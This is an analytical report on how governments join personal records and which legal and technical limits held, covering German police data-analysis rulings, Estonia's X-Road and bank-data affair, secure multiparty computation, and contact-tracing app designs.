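| What the statute allows | When the police may use it |
|---|---|
| Broad data and methods that can produce detailed profiles or draw in uninvolved people | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
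| Data and methods narrow enough to make the intrusion clearly less serious | Either an identifiable danger to a fairly weighty interest, or the protection of a particularly weighty one |
| Little more than officers could find slowly by hand, or results about places instead of people | Purpose limitation may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts that indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who is involved, at least well enough for the police to aim the measure at those people. For example, the police may run a broad analysis if a man has bought chemicals for a bomb and written to a friend about attacking a synagogue next month. But they may not analyze all their files just to find people whose lives resemble those of past attackers.

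Legislatures can reduce the intrusion by narrowing the data. They can exclude biometrics or information from intelligence services, cover only suspects and their close contacts, set short storage periods, or require officers to add files by hand for each analysis. The number of people with access also affects how severe the intrusion is.

They can also restrict the method of analysis. Looking up a known name is the least intrusive. A search is more intrusive if it starts without a suspect and looks for statistical anomalies, and still more so if the software rates how dangerous a particular person is.

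The judges held that police may use self-learning systems only with extra procedural safeguards, because these systems can develop search criteria that no officer chose, which makes errors and discrimination hard to detect. A legislature that wants to permit analysis before an identifiable danger exists must rule out self-learning systems in the statute itself. The judges also warned that third parties might secretly manipulate or access data through software from private companies or foreign states.

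The court found the Hesse and Hamburg statutes unconstitutional because they let police use almost any data and any method to prevent certain serious crimes, without requiring an identifiable danger. It voided Hamburg's provision, which the police there had never used. It let Hesse keep using its provision until September 30, 2023, at the latest, under strict temporary conditions that included written reasons in every case.

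The court did not decide whether the rules on oversight, transparency and purpose limitation were adequate, because the complaints had not properly challenged them. It learned at the hearing that the police were not labeling data by origin. Without labels, the platform could hardly filter out material from wiretaps before an analysis.

### Hesse and the other states after the ruling

Hesse rewrote its law in 2023. The new version lists the kinds of data that the police platform, hessenDATA, may use. It limits each officer to less data when more officers have access, and it allows more complex analysis for more serious reasons. In December 2024 the state also lifted restrictions on AI, saying it wanted AI to extend what hessenDATA could do. If the change allows analysis before an identifiable danger exists, it conflicts with the 2023 judgment.

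The most detailed criticism is in a brief that the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, wrote for a complaint against the revised law. The complaint was still before the court in 2026. In the brief, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) cite reporters' findings that police now use hessenDATA about 15,000 times a year and that the amount of data going into the system has not fallen. The police had hidden some hits from the system's roughly 2,000 users, but the software still processed the underlying records.

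The authors oppose the law, and the two usage figures may not count the same thing. Still, there is no sign that the ruling made use of the platform rare. Hesse, with about 6.3 million residents, uses hessenDATA roughly six times as often per person as Indian agencies use NATGRID. But NATGRID gives access to far more travel and financial records, so frequency of use alone does not show which system is more intrusive.

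Kurz and colleagues also object that the law requires logs of who opened the application but not of how the software combined the data inside it. An auditor could see that an officer ran a search but not why a particular person appeared in the results. Palantir's staff maintain and update the system, and an update can change how it weighs connections. The brief adds that Hessian psychiatric hospitals must now tell the police before releasing certain patients who were held as a danger to others, and that this information can enter the analysis.

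Bavaria took a similar course. On the day of the 2023 ruling, its interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a legal basis for the state's own Palantir system, VeRA, according to the trade magazine euro security. A Fraunhofer institute inspected the source code, at a cost of €430,000. According to Kurz and colleagues, the institute could neither estimate how often the system raised false alarms nor follow later changes to the software. Bavaria passed its law in 2024. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) challenged it in July 2025, arguing among other things that the law's cross-references to other statutes leave its limits unclear.

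North Rhine-Westphalia also uses Palantir software. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in 2025 before its parliament had authorized the police to use the software. The parliament passed the law later that year.

Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of such laws at the federal and state levels. He counts the 2023 ruling among nearly three dozen decisions on the information powers of security agencies, in which the court has typically required changes to the law instead of rejecting the power altogether. A legislature therefore risks little by claiming too much power, since the court will probably only require it to revise the law.

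Two other critiques concern the data that the platforms take in. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the court's detailed advice, above all its advice to limit which files the platforms include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that keeping the data in a permanent pool is an intrusion in itself, even before anyone runs a search. The police could link files for a single case and then separate them again, but the laws let them keep suspects, victims and witnesses together in one pool, with no minimum reason for including a person and no general time limit. The court's case law gives this view some support. In October 2024, the court objected to the rules for the information network that federal and state police share, because they lacked an adequate threshold for storing people's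 data and adequate limits on how long the police could keep it.

### Federal plans as of late 2026

The federal interior ministry had already drafted powers for automated data analysis in 2024, according to Verfassungsblog's *Welche Daten?* (2024). Newer bills would give such powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) objects that the bills do nothing to stop officers who are looking for a specific piece of information from searching far more data than they need. The powers were still only planned on October 20, according to the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

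The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has moved faster on other powers. In July it backed live facial recognition for the Federal Police and scheduled the final vote on the bill for September 25, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). By mid-November it had passed a broad reform of the intelligence services that includes new AI powers. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, argue that a sense of urgency about security has led the legislature to take less care than usual. They find it hard to see why the foreign and domestic services face different restrictions when the domestic service needs closer control.

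The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy and human oversight in high-risk AI systems. *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer 2026) concludes that police analysis tools will usually count as high-risk. The requirements did not yet apply in late 2026.

### Register modernization and the tax number

Germany is also connecting its civilian records, but to spare people paperwork. New parents applying for a benefit have often had to get a birth certificate from one office and take it to another. Under the Register Modernization Act of 2021, the second office can request the record directly from the first if the parents agree.

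The offices use the tax number to find the right child. Germany has assigned this eleven-digit number to every resident, including newborns, since 2008, and its digits contain no information about the person. The act makes the number a common identifier in more than 50 registers, including those for residents, vehicles and pensions. Agencies keep their own registers, so the design is federated.

The law groups agencies into sectors, such as justice, health and social affairs. A request from one sector to another has to pass through a technical intermediary, which checks whether that type of office may request that type of data from that type of register. It does not check whether the office has a good reason to request data about a particular person. The intermediary logs the request and forwards the encrypted reply without reading it. Requests within a sector can skip the intermediary, so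 the broader the sectors are, the fewer requests it checks.

Citizens can use a website called the "data protection cockpit" to see which agencies have sent each other data about them under their tax number. Estonia has a similar log. Germany has been slow to introduce its system, and by 2025 the cockpit covered only a small part of the planned exchanges.

Critics say a common number undoes the separation that the 1983 judgment was meant to protect. Germany had particular reasons to be wary of one. East Germany gave its residents a personal number in 1970, which the secret police also used, and a West German parliamentary committee rejected a similar plan in 1976. Parliament originally restricted the tax number to taxation, but the 2021 act lifted that restriction for dozens of registers.

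Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, and others preferred the Austrian model. Austria uses each person's secret master number to compute a different number for each sector, with a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. A health agency and a tax agency therefore hold different numbers for the same person and cannot match their files by comparing those numbers.

The government replied that the 1983 judgment was aimed at comprehensive profiles and did not forbid every shared number. It pointed out that the data stays in separate registers, that the act limits what agencies may use the number for and makes misuse a crime, and that the intermediaries and the cockpit guard against abuse. It also argued that converting so many registers to the Austrian model would take longer and cost more.

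The intermediaries protect only data exchanged through the official route. If someone copies two registers, or a future government orders agencies to hand them over, whoever has the copies can use the shared number to join them as easily as files seeded with Aadhaar numbers. The Austrian model would make this only somewhat harder, because German registers hold accurate names, birth dates and birthplaces, which linkage programs can match without a shared number. So most of the protection depends on the rules about who may obtain the files.

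### Which limits held

The most durable limit has been the requirement that a specific statute authorize new data powers. Governments have repeatedly had to put these powers into public bills, which opponents could read and challenge in court. India built NATGRID without such a bill. The ban on using the most sensitive material has also largely lasted. Even the revised Hessian law excludes from the platform data gathered by bugging homes or by full remote searches of computers.

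Limits that depended on a legislature's restraint were less effective. Parliament extended the tax number beyond taxes, and Hesse lifted its restrictions on AI less than two years after the judgment. *KI für alle* (Jennissen 2026) describes AI as the defining feature of the current police laws, some of which would also turn the internet into a police database. Purpose limitation has also failed to prevent particular abuses. In 2021, police in Mainz obtained visitor data from the Luca contact-tracing app, although the law allowed that data to be used only for fighting infection.

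The court is also slow. Hesse ran its platform for about six years before the judges ruled, and the complaint against the replacement law dates from 2024. In the meantime, few ordinary cases reach the lower courts, because people rarely discover that software has analyzed their records, and police forces come to rely on the product. Kelber (2026) argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* that these systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) add in *A New Operating System of the State* that such software shapes which information officials see, whichever company supplies it.

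German police use joined data under elected governments, and independent judges have forced them to change the rules, so none of this amounts to power concentration. A government that wanted to escape those judges would be a harder case. In December 2024 parliament wrote the Constitutional Court's basic structure into the constitution, including its judges' twelve-year terms, so changing it now takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. This makes the court harder to capture, but it still has no police of its own to enforce its rulings. If a government in Hesse defied a ruling, it would already have the joined files and some 2,000 people with access to them.

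## Estonia: separate databases joined by a logged exchange

Estonia has moved nearly all its public services online but keeps the records behind them in separate databases. A government that wanted a combined file like the one Hesse's police already have would first have to build it. The records would be easy to combine because each of Estonia's 1.4 million residents has an eleven-digit ID code that agencies, banks and hospitals all use. The safeguards are rules about who may request which data, and software that applies those rules and logs the requests.

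In the mid-1990s, someone illegally combined copies of several Estonian state registers and sold the result, which became known as the "superdatabase". In 2001 the government introduced X-Road, a data exchange layer that connects separate databases. Finland and Iceland have since adopted it. In 2025 the nickname "superdatabase" was also applied to a plan by the Estonian state.

### One request through X-Road

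Suppose an official in Tartu has to confirm that a family applying for a kindergarten place lives in the city. The national population register holds the address. The official logs in to the city's software and enters the child's ID code.

The software passes the question to the city's security server, a gateway between an X-Road member's systems and the internet. The security server signs the question with the city's secret key. A certificate from an approved provider shows that the key belongs to the city, so the population register can tell who is asking. If anyone changed even one character of the question on the way, the signature would no longer match.

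The city's security server then opens an encrypted connection to the register's security server and sends the question directly. A central server distributes the list of members and trusted certificate providers, but the questions and replies never pass through it, so an intruder there would not find a copy of everyone's data.

The register's security server checks the signature and then looks up which services Tartu may use. The owner of the data sets these access rights separately for each service. One service might return only the municipality where a child lives, while another returns the whole entry, including parents and former addresses. If Tartu has permission only for the first, the official sees only the municipality.

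Both security servers log the signed messages, and a trusted outside service timestamps the entries to prove they existed at a given moment. Neither side can later deny the exchange or secretly alter it, because the other has a matching record.

| Element | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Which organization is asking | Whether the right employee is using its account |
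| Signature | Nobody altered the message | Whether the official had a good reason to send it |
| Encryption | Outsiders cannot read the message in transit | What the recipient does with the reply |
| Access right | The data's owner permits this type of request | Whether the law lets the owner permit it |
| Log and timestamp | The exchange took place at a certain time | Whether anyone will ever read the entry |

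Estonia's Public Information Act also forbids agencies to set up separate databases to collect the same data. Residents who move report their new address once, and any agency that needs it has to get it from the population register.

Under this rule, a hostile government would find fewer duplicates than the Dutch "J" lists left in 1946, although agencies can still save the replies they receive. The rule also makes it harder to refuse data to a misbehaving agency. If dozens of agencies depend on one register for addresses, its head cannot cut off one of them without stopping that agency's ordinary work.

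### What the logs catch

Residents can read part of the record through the Data Tracker, which has been on the state's web portal since 2017 and shows which agencies have looked at their data. A resident who finds an entry they can't explain can ask the agency for its reason or complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate, the national privacy regulator.

Logs have led to punishment mainly for personal snooping. The inspectorate has issued fines, usually small, to police officers and health workers who looked up former partners, relatives or acquaintances. Such offenses are fairly easy to prove, because the log records the lookup and the officer has no investigation to justify it.

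Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, said the tracker had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). But agencies join it voluntarily, and in November 2026 it covered 22 databases, about 7% of the roughly 300 that the government wants to include. For most state databases, then, residents can't use the tracker to find out whether anyone has looked at their data.

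In July 2021 a man in Tallinn stole more than 286,000 photographs from the state's identity documents database, enough for about a fifth of the population. He had collected people's names and ID codes, which are not secret in Estonia. A state service let residents download their own document photos, and a flaw in it allowed him to pose as them using forged certificates. The database released the photographs because the requests came through an authorized service.

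Officials noticed the unusual number of requests and closed the service, and police arrested the man within days. The logs helped to catch him but did not prevent the theft. A cap on lookups would have protected most people despite the flaw, as with the stolen caseworker account in the earlier example. *Do the New Powers of the Financial Intelligence Unit Endanger Personal Data*, Keerov's commentary for an Estonian law firm, cites the theft as a warning about larger data stores, where a break-in could expose many kinds of data at once.

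### Bank statements without a clear law

In July 2025, it came to light that agencies had been reading people's bank statements without a clear legal basis. The officials had valid accounts, and the software gave them access as intended. The office of Ülle Madise, then the Chancellor of Justice, uncovered the problem. The Chancellor is an independent official who checks laws against the constitution and investigates complaints about the state.

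The agencies used the enforcement register, a Justice Ministry system related to debt collection that also transmits the state's queries to banks. The banks keep the data and answer each query electronically. The government had no central database of bank records, but an official could still obtain a customer's full transaction history. This supports CDT's view that a federated system can do much of what a centralized one can.

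State bodies sent banks tens of thousands of queries between January 1, 2024, and February 28, 2025, according to the Office of the Chancellor of Justice's *2024/2025 Overview of the Chancellor of Justice of Estonia Activities* (2026). The number of people investigated could be much smaller. Maris Lauri, a member of parliament and former justice minister, explained in ERR News' *Reform MP* that an agency that does not know where someone banks asks eight or nine banks, with separate queries for whether an account exists, what its number is and how much it holds. Three queries to each of nine banks make 27 queries about one person, so 27,000 queries could concern only 1,000 people.

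Lauri said that requests for full statements were rare. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* (2025) reports that the Estonian bank LHV counted 1,289 occasions between January 2020 and July 18, 2025, on which the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), the agency that investigates money laundering, had unlawfully obtained LHV customers' statements. LHV gave notice that it would claim a contractual penalty of €247.5 million, or about €192,000 per statement.

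Madise pointed out in ERR News' *Justice chancellor* that a list of all someone's transactions shows their habits, beliefs, whereabouts and social circle, and she compared access to it with surveillance. Criminal investigators need permission from a court or a prosecutor to get a suspect's phone records, which show only that a call took place or where the phone was. The FIU had been obtaining bank statements, which reveal more, in administrative proceedings that required no such permission.

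Her findings concerned missing legal authority. She did not report that anyone had used the statements for blackmail or against political opponents.

### Why the logs did not expose it sooner

These queries were recorded, since LHV could count its own back to 2020. But a log can show when an official opened a bank statement and for which case without showing whether the law lets her agency see statements at all. Snooping stands out in a log because most lookups are legitimate. Here every agency's permission had the same defect, so no entry looked different from the rest.

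Baltic News' *Justice chancellor* reports that agencies received those permissions automatically because they had used the older system that the enforcement register replaced on January 1, 2024. The register then ran for 18 months without the founding regulation that Estonian law requires before anyone may use a state database. In the terms of the X-Road table, the software was checking for access rights whose legality nobody had reviewed.

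Account holders could not report misuse either. An explanatory memorandum published by the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, acknowledges that automated exchange was making bank data easier to obtain while people had no effective way to see queries about them. The law did not specify who should inform them, or how. Any system would keep some queries secret, because a suspect who learns of police inquiries may move the money.

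Supervisors could have asked the legal question, but the Office of the Chancellor of Justice found that checks on whether queries were justified were only a formality and that nobody outside the system supervised its use. Logs that nobody reads critically have also failed to restrain American police searches of license plate camera data. The Chancellor's staff check covert surveillance differently, by reading the files and judging the reasons. On recent visits, they learned that officers at two police stations had put the wrong person under surveillance. Both operations could have looked properly authorized in a log.

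### Cutting off access

Because the banks stored the data separately, access to it could be restricted once the problem was public. Pakosta suspended the FIU's and the tax authority's access through the enforcement register that summer. LHV refused to give the FIU any statements, and in the spring of 2026 an administrative court in Tallinn ruled that the bank was entitled to refuse. The FIU appealed, according to Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026).

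If the state had kept copies of everyone's bank statements in its own database, LHV could not have withheld them. A private bank with its own lawyers is also better placed to refuse a request for data than an agency whose head answers to a minister.

The refusal made it harder to trace stolen money. The FIU's head, Matis Mäeker, described a fraud in which the money went abroad one day and had been spread over accounts at 14 institutions by the next. Recovery becomes less likely each day. He said that if Finland asked where money stolen from a Finnish organization had gone after it reached an Estonian account, the FIU might be unable to answer. Countries that respond slowly to such requests also tend to get slow responses to their own.

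An earlier government memorandum, *Maksukorralduse seaduse ning rahapesu ja terrorismi rahastamise tõkestamise seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu*, argues that gathering bank data without the register is slow, clumsy and costly, including for the banks. It presents new legislation as a way to restore trust in arrangements that had existed since April 2017, with no important legal change. Madise objected that parliament had never properly authorized those arrangements, although eight years of routine use had made them seem lawful to the people who relied on them.

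### The superdatabase bill

The FIU also wanted to analyze records in bulk. On June 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the Chancellor's findings, the Riigikogu passed amendments that would have let it draw on 11 databases and search them with data mining and machine learning. Critics called the planned system a superdatabase. It would have moved Estonia partway from a federation toward a data warehouse, because the FIU would have transferred data from the original registers into its own system.

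Keerov describes a plan with two parts. If the FIU already suspected someone, it could process detailed information about that person's relationships, jobs, accounts, property, vehicles and taxes. For "strategic analysis", it could look for patterns and anomalies among people and companies that nobody had reported, but with fewer sources. For individuals, these were the registers of businesses, their real owners and licensed economic activity, plus reports from banks and others.

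Before the bulk data arrived, software would replace each name and ID code with another code, a step called pseudonymization. If the analysis then found signs of money laundering, an FIU official could restore the person's identity with permission from the FIU's own data protection officer. The government expected officials to restore the identities of fewer than 200 people a year. The system could also build profiles that estimated how likely a person was to be involved in money laundering or related crimes.

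The government had good reasons to want better tools. One of Europe's biggest money laundering scandals involved the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, which handled about €200 billion for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious. The bill's supporters said that criminals moved faster than the FIU, whose analyses could take months because staff had to request data piece by piece. As safeguards, they proposed that the Data Protection Inspectorate supervise the system and that the FIU report to a parliamentary committee every year. Riigikogu's *Rahapesu ja terrorismi rahastamise tõkestamise seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the bill's memorandum, argued that clear rules on what data the FIU processed, and why, would make its work more transparent.

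Speed is a better argument for quick individual queries than for bulk analysis. An investigator tracing stolen money through 14 institutions needs prompt answers about particular accounts. Bulk analysis looks for schemes that no bank has noticed, which requires examining many people who have done nothing suspicious. Keerov suggests a narrower version that would automatically analyze only people already named in a report. The FIU received more than 14,000 reports in 2024, so this version would still have had plenty of data to analyze.

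Pseudonymization protects people less here than it may seem to. Someone with access to the coded data could pick out a person who owns 40% of one small company and sits on the board of another, look for that combination in Estonia's public business register, and probably find the name. The experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that AI agents are good at this sort of matching.

The Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Amendments to the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act Are in Conflict* sets out objections that the chamber and the Bar Association sent to the president. The two groups said the government had rushed the bill to qualify for EU recovery money, had not properly assessed its effect on data protection, and had ignored the EU's AI Act. The chamber's director agreed that Estonia could now analyze its data more effectively than ever, but said this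 alone was not a reason to do so.

Madise went further in the foreword to her annual report, writing that Estonians had never agreed to a "preventive state", which processes data on everyone to remove even the possibility of risk. She argued that every country has people who would gladly seize a monopoly of power, and that a technical system of total control would let them suffocate resistance. She named three conditions under which honest people have nothing to fear: a democratic state under the rule of law, real oversight of those in power, and decentralized registers.

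### The president's refusal

On July 3, 2025, President Alar Karis refused to sign the law. He gave his reasons in a formal decision, *Rahapesu ja terrorismi rahastamise tõkestamise seaduse ning rahvusvahelise sanktsiooni seaduse muutmise seaduse* (Vabariigi President, 2025). Like the German court in 1983, he relied on a right to informational self-determination, which Estonia's Supreme Court has derived from the constitution.

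Karis concentrated on secrecy. The law let the FIU refuse to tell people what it was doing with their data if an answer would obstruct the prevention of crime, harm other people's rights or break an agreement with a foreign partner. He accepted these grounds, but the law also allowed a refusal whenever an answer would hinder the FIU in its legal tasks. Since the law defined those tasks very broadly, the FIU could decide for itself when to refuse.

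Mäeker had defended the secrecy before a parliamentary committee, arguing that a money launderer who asked and learned that the FIU had no file on him would know he was safe, while one who learned that it had a file would start to cover his tracks. Karis replied that the ground of preventing crime already covered both situations, so they could not justify the additional ground. The bill's authors had also said that people could request their data from the original registers, but Karis noted that people could not find out from those registers why the FIU had combined their data or how much of it the FIU had used.

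Karis thought safeguards were especially important for automated processing and for a database that might receive information about health, religion and political beliefs through banks' reports. Unlike Germany's court in 2023, he did not treat the joint analysis of lawfully held data as a separate intrusion that needs its own threshold. Parliament could therefore meet his main objection by narrowing the bill's secrecy clause and still permit the data mining.

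When the law came back to the Riigikogu, which had passed the same text in June, nobody voted to pass it unchanged. According to ERR News' *Money laundering 'superdatabase' amendment fails to gain a single Riigikogu vote*, 70 members voted against, 17 abstained and 14 were absent. The result was partly procedural, because members who wanted to amend the law also had to vote against the unamended version. The vote opened a period for proposing changes.

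Estonian politicians do not oppose all central databases or all uses of AI on joined records. ERR News' *Estonian lawmakers approve new nationwide loan register* reports that lawmakers voted 73 to 3 for a register of people's loans, which lenders must check before they lend more. Since 2020, the Unemployment Insurance Fund has used a machine learning model to estimate, from its own data and other databases, how likely a jobseeker is to find work. The counselor sees the ten factors that most affect the estimate and makes every decision. The Office of the Chancellor of Justice watched counselors use the model and found no violation of clients' rights. The people the model assesses have come to the state for help, whereas the superdatabase would have examined people who had no reason to expect it.

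### Narrower powers in 2026

After the defeat, the government prioritized restoring access to bank data. Madise judged its first draft, from September 2025, still unconstitutional. By June 2026 the government had brought a more detailed bill to parliament, which the Riigikogu (2026) summarized after the first reading. The bill would require the tax authority to explain in each order why it could not get the information from the taxpayer. It would also shorten the periods for keeping data and set out when the FIU could restrict people's access to information about themselves, which was the issue over which Karis had rejected the earlier law. People would have to be told about a request for their statement, but only after five years and once the legal reasons for secrecy had ended.

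The Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) pressed for speed, noting in its annual report that MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for evaluating controls on money laundering, had begun a new round of assessments that would test how well Estonia's system works in practice. Mäeker said the country had no more time to lose.

Parliament approved the new rules in late October. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports that the FIU may request a statement only as far as a specific proceeding requires, and only if it cannot get the information another way. It must record why each request is necessary and which law permits it, two facts the old logs lacked. The Data Protection Inspectorate must review the requests regularly. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, was relieved and called the long interruption a disproportionate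 response to the Chancellor's concerns.

Madise, who had become president that autumn, then had to decide whether to sign the law. At the end of October she had neither signed it nor sent it back. The new rules govern individual requests to banks, which are much narrower than the bulk analysis of 2025.

The National Audit Office is now also examining the FIU's wider access. According to Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (2026), it will test whether the FIU's queries to state databases follow its rules, whether staff have the right access, and whether anyone can check a query afterward. The office expects to publish its findings in the third quarter of 2027, two years after the affair began.

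In November the government also approved a bill that would give the Data Tracker a legal basis and extend it to about 300 databases, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. Daily Baltic reports that people under investigation would be notified only after the proceedings ended. Parliament still has to pass the bill. If it does, a future government that wants to search records secretly would have to turn off notices that residents have come to expect, or stretch the exception for ongoing proceedings.

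### Linking records that nobody can read

Ten years before the argument over the superdatabase, Estonian researchers linked tax and education records with secure multiparty computation, a set of methods that let several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. Their work showed that data can sometimes be analyzed without anyone holding it in readable form, which much of the later argument assumed was impossible.

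The simplest version splits each number into random-looking shares. Suppose Mari earns €1,200 a month and Jaan earns €800, and a statistician wants only their average. Mari's agency picks two random numbers between 0 and 9,999, such as 4,317 and 8,052. It then calculates a third, 8,831, so that the three add up to 21,200, whose last four digits are Mari's income. The agency sends each number to a different server. Jaan's agency does the same with his income. Each server adds the shares it holds and keeps only the last four digits of the total.

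| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mari | 4,317 | 8,052 | 8,831 | 1,200 |
| Jaan | 6,940 | 2,275 | 1,585 | 800 |
| Both together | 1,257 | 327 | 416 | 2,000 |

The servers publish only the bottom row, which adds up to 2,000, so the average is €1,000. Server A received 4,317 and 6,940, which are equally compatible with any incomes, so an intruder who copied everything on that server would learn nothing about Mari or Jaan.

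The 2015 Estonian study examined whether students fail to graduate on time because they take jobs. Technology companies suspected that they were hiring computing students away from their degrees. Researchers had to match each student's record to that student's earnings, but tax secrecy prevented the tax authority from handing over its files. Software at the tax authority and the education ministry therefore split the data into shares before it left either agency. The study used about ten million tax records and half a million education records, and gave little support to the companies' suspicion.

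Statisticians at the research center CentAR wrote the analyses and received totals and statistical estimates without opening any individual records. This made the work slower and more awkward than usual, because an analyst who cannot look at the data has trouble spotting a misplaced decimal point and has to plan most of the analysis in advance.

Outputs can also reveal private data even when the inputs are hidden. If an analyst learns that ten people earn €12,000 in total, and that the same group without Mari earns €10,800, the analyst can work out Mari's income by subtraction. Someone has to refuse questions about groups that are too small or too similar, much as X-Road's data owners decide which services to allow. The FIU might have been able to use the same technique to search the superdatabase's registers without receiving a readable copy. But the search would still reveal names at the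 end, and people would have to decide which patterns justified that.

The protection also depends on who runs the servers. In the simple sum above, two servers that pooled their shares would still lack the third. But to link records, the servers must compare hidden ID codes, which requires them to exchange some information. In the Estonian system, this meant that any two of the three servers could together uncover the data. The hosts were the state's Information System Authority, the Finance Ministry's IT center and Cybernetica, a private company. Because the first two belonged to the government, a government willing to break the rules could have ordered them to cooperate and read the records without Cybernetica's help.

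## Contact-tracing apps: one task built in central and decentralized forms

During the pandemic, some governments decentralized further than Estonia, which splits data across servers, and left sensitive data on citizens' own phones. Between 2020 and 2022, dozens of countries built apps to warn people who had spent time near someone with COVID-19. Some apps used a government server to work out who had met whom, while others did this on each person's phone. Because the apps shared the same task, they are the closest thing to a natural experiment on data architecture, although governments chose their own designs and also differed in their laws and infection rates.

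### One infection, two designs

Suppose Mei sits next to Arun, a stranger, on a bus for half an hour and tests positive three days later. She couldn't name him to a human contact tracer. Both centralized and decentralized apps address this by using Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to record contacts. Each phone broadcasts a random-looking code and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. The codes change often, so a shop with a Bluetooth receiver can't easily track a customer from day to day.

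Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Users had to give the health ministry their phone number, according to Approov, a software security company. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) explains how such a central design works. The server keeps a permanent identifier for each user, makes temporary codes from it and sends them to the user's phone. Suppose Mei and Arun ride the same bus, and Mei's phone stores the codes from Arun's. When Mei tests positive, she lets her phone upload all the codes it has stored. The server identifies the ones it made for Arun, and the authorities alert him.

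Troncoso and colleagues proposed a decentralized alternative called DP-3T. Here Mei's phone picks its own secret key, and she doesn't register anywhere. In the simplest version, the phone makes each day's key by putting the previous day's key through a hash function, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse:

new key = H(old key)

The phone then generates the day's codes from the day's key. If it changes codes every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day.

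After Mei tests positive, her phone sends a server the key for the first day on which she was contagious. Every other phone downloads that key, calculates the codes Mei's phone has broadcast since that day, and checks whether it received any of them. Arun's phone finds a match, estimates his risk from the strength and duration of the signal, and warns him. Mei's phone switches to an unrelated key so that nobody can use the old one to follow her.

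Apple and Google built a very similar system into their phone operating systems. It generates a new random key each day. SwissCovid, released as a pilot on May 25, 2020, was the first official app to use it, according to Ahmed and colleagues' *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020).

| Step | TraceTogether | DP-3T and Apple-Google |
|---|---|---|
| Signing up | The ministry has Mei's phone number | Nobody learns who she is |
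| Meeting on the bus | Only the server can tell whose codes are whose | Only the phone that made a code can tell |
| Positive test | The server learns whom Mei met | The server learns Mei's codes but not whom she met |
| Warning | The authorities know they are warning Arun | Only Arun's phone knows, unless he tells someone |

Under both designs, the health authority knows who is infected because it handles the tests. The designs differ mainly in what they reveal about the people an infected person has met, such as a passenger on the same bus. If 1,000 infected people each upload 50 contacts, a central server receives records of up to 50,000 meetings, most of them with people who aren't ill. Troncoso and colleagues warn that the server could combine these uploads into a map of who meets whom, and when. A group trying to stay in power could use such a map to find an opposition organizer's associates.

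A central server can also identify people from codes that someone else has collected. Police could put a Bluetooth receiver in a square during a demonstration and use the server to find out whose phones were there. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) makes this objection to PEPP-PT, a European design in which health authorities generate the codes. There is no public evidence that Singapore used TraceTogether this way.

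A different weakness of the decentralized design is that it protects Mei less well than Arun. A neighbor with some technical skill could modify the app to record when each code arrived. Once Mei's key was public, the neighbor could see that the infected person had been nearby at 8:10 and 18:40, and might guess who it was. Tang's *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concludes that DP-3T leaks too much about infected users. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that any app that warns people reveals something about who is infected.

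### Singapore's promise

In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's digital government program, assured the public that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing, according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* The government later made a 70% sign-up rate a condition for relaxing restrictions further. Opposition leader Singh (2021) recalled that sign-ups hovered around 50% in early December and reportedly reached 70% on December 21.

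Two weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021) answered for the home affairs ministry in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, saying the police could obtain it for criminal investigations, as they could any other data. The next day, Balakrishnan (2021) explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets police order anyone to produce data. He said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." Malay Mail (2021) reported that the police had already used TraceTogether data once, in a murder investigation.

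Balakrishnan stressed that the app never recorded location, that phones encrypted their logs and deleted entries after 25 days, and that police could get a log only by demanding someone's phone or token, a small device for people who didn't use the app. But storing the logs on phones offered little protection against the state, because the government ran the server that had issued the codes in the logs and that police needed to interpret them.

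Ministers defended the police power itself. Balakrishnan argued that it would be unreasonable to put any class of data out of reach when lives are at stake, and noted that police can already demand bank and phone records. This is a strong argument for a murder case, but people had joined on other terms. A member of the opposition Workers' Party (2021) complained that several ministers had given blanket assurances since at least mid-2020.

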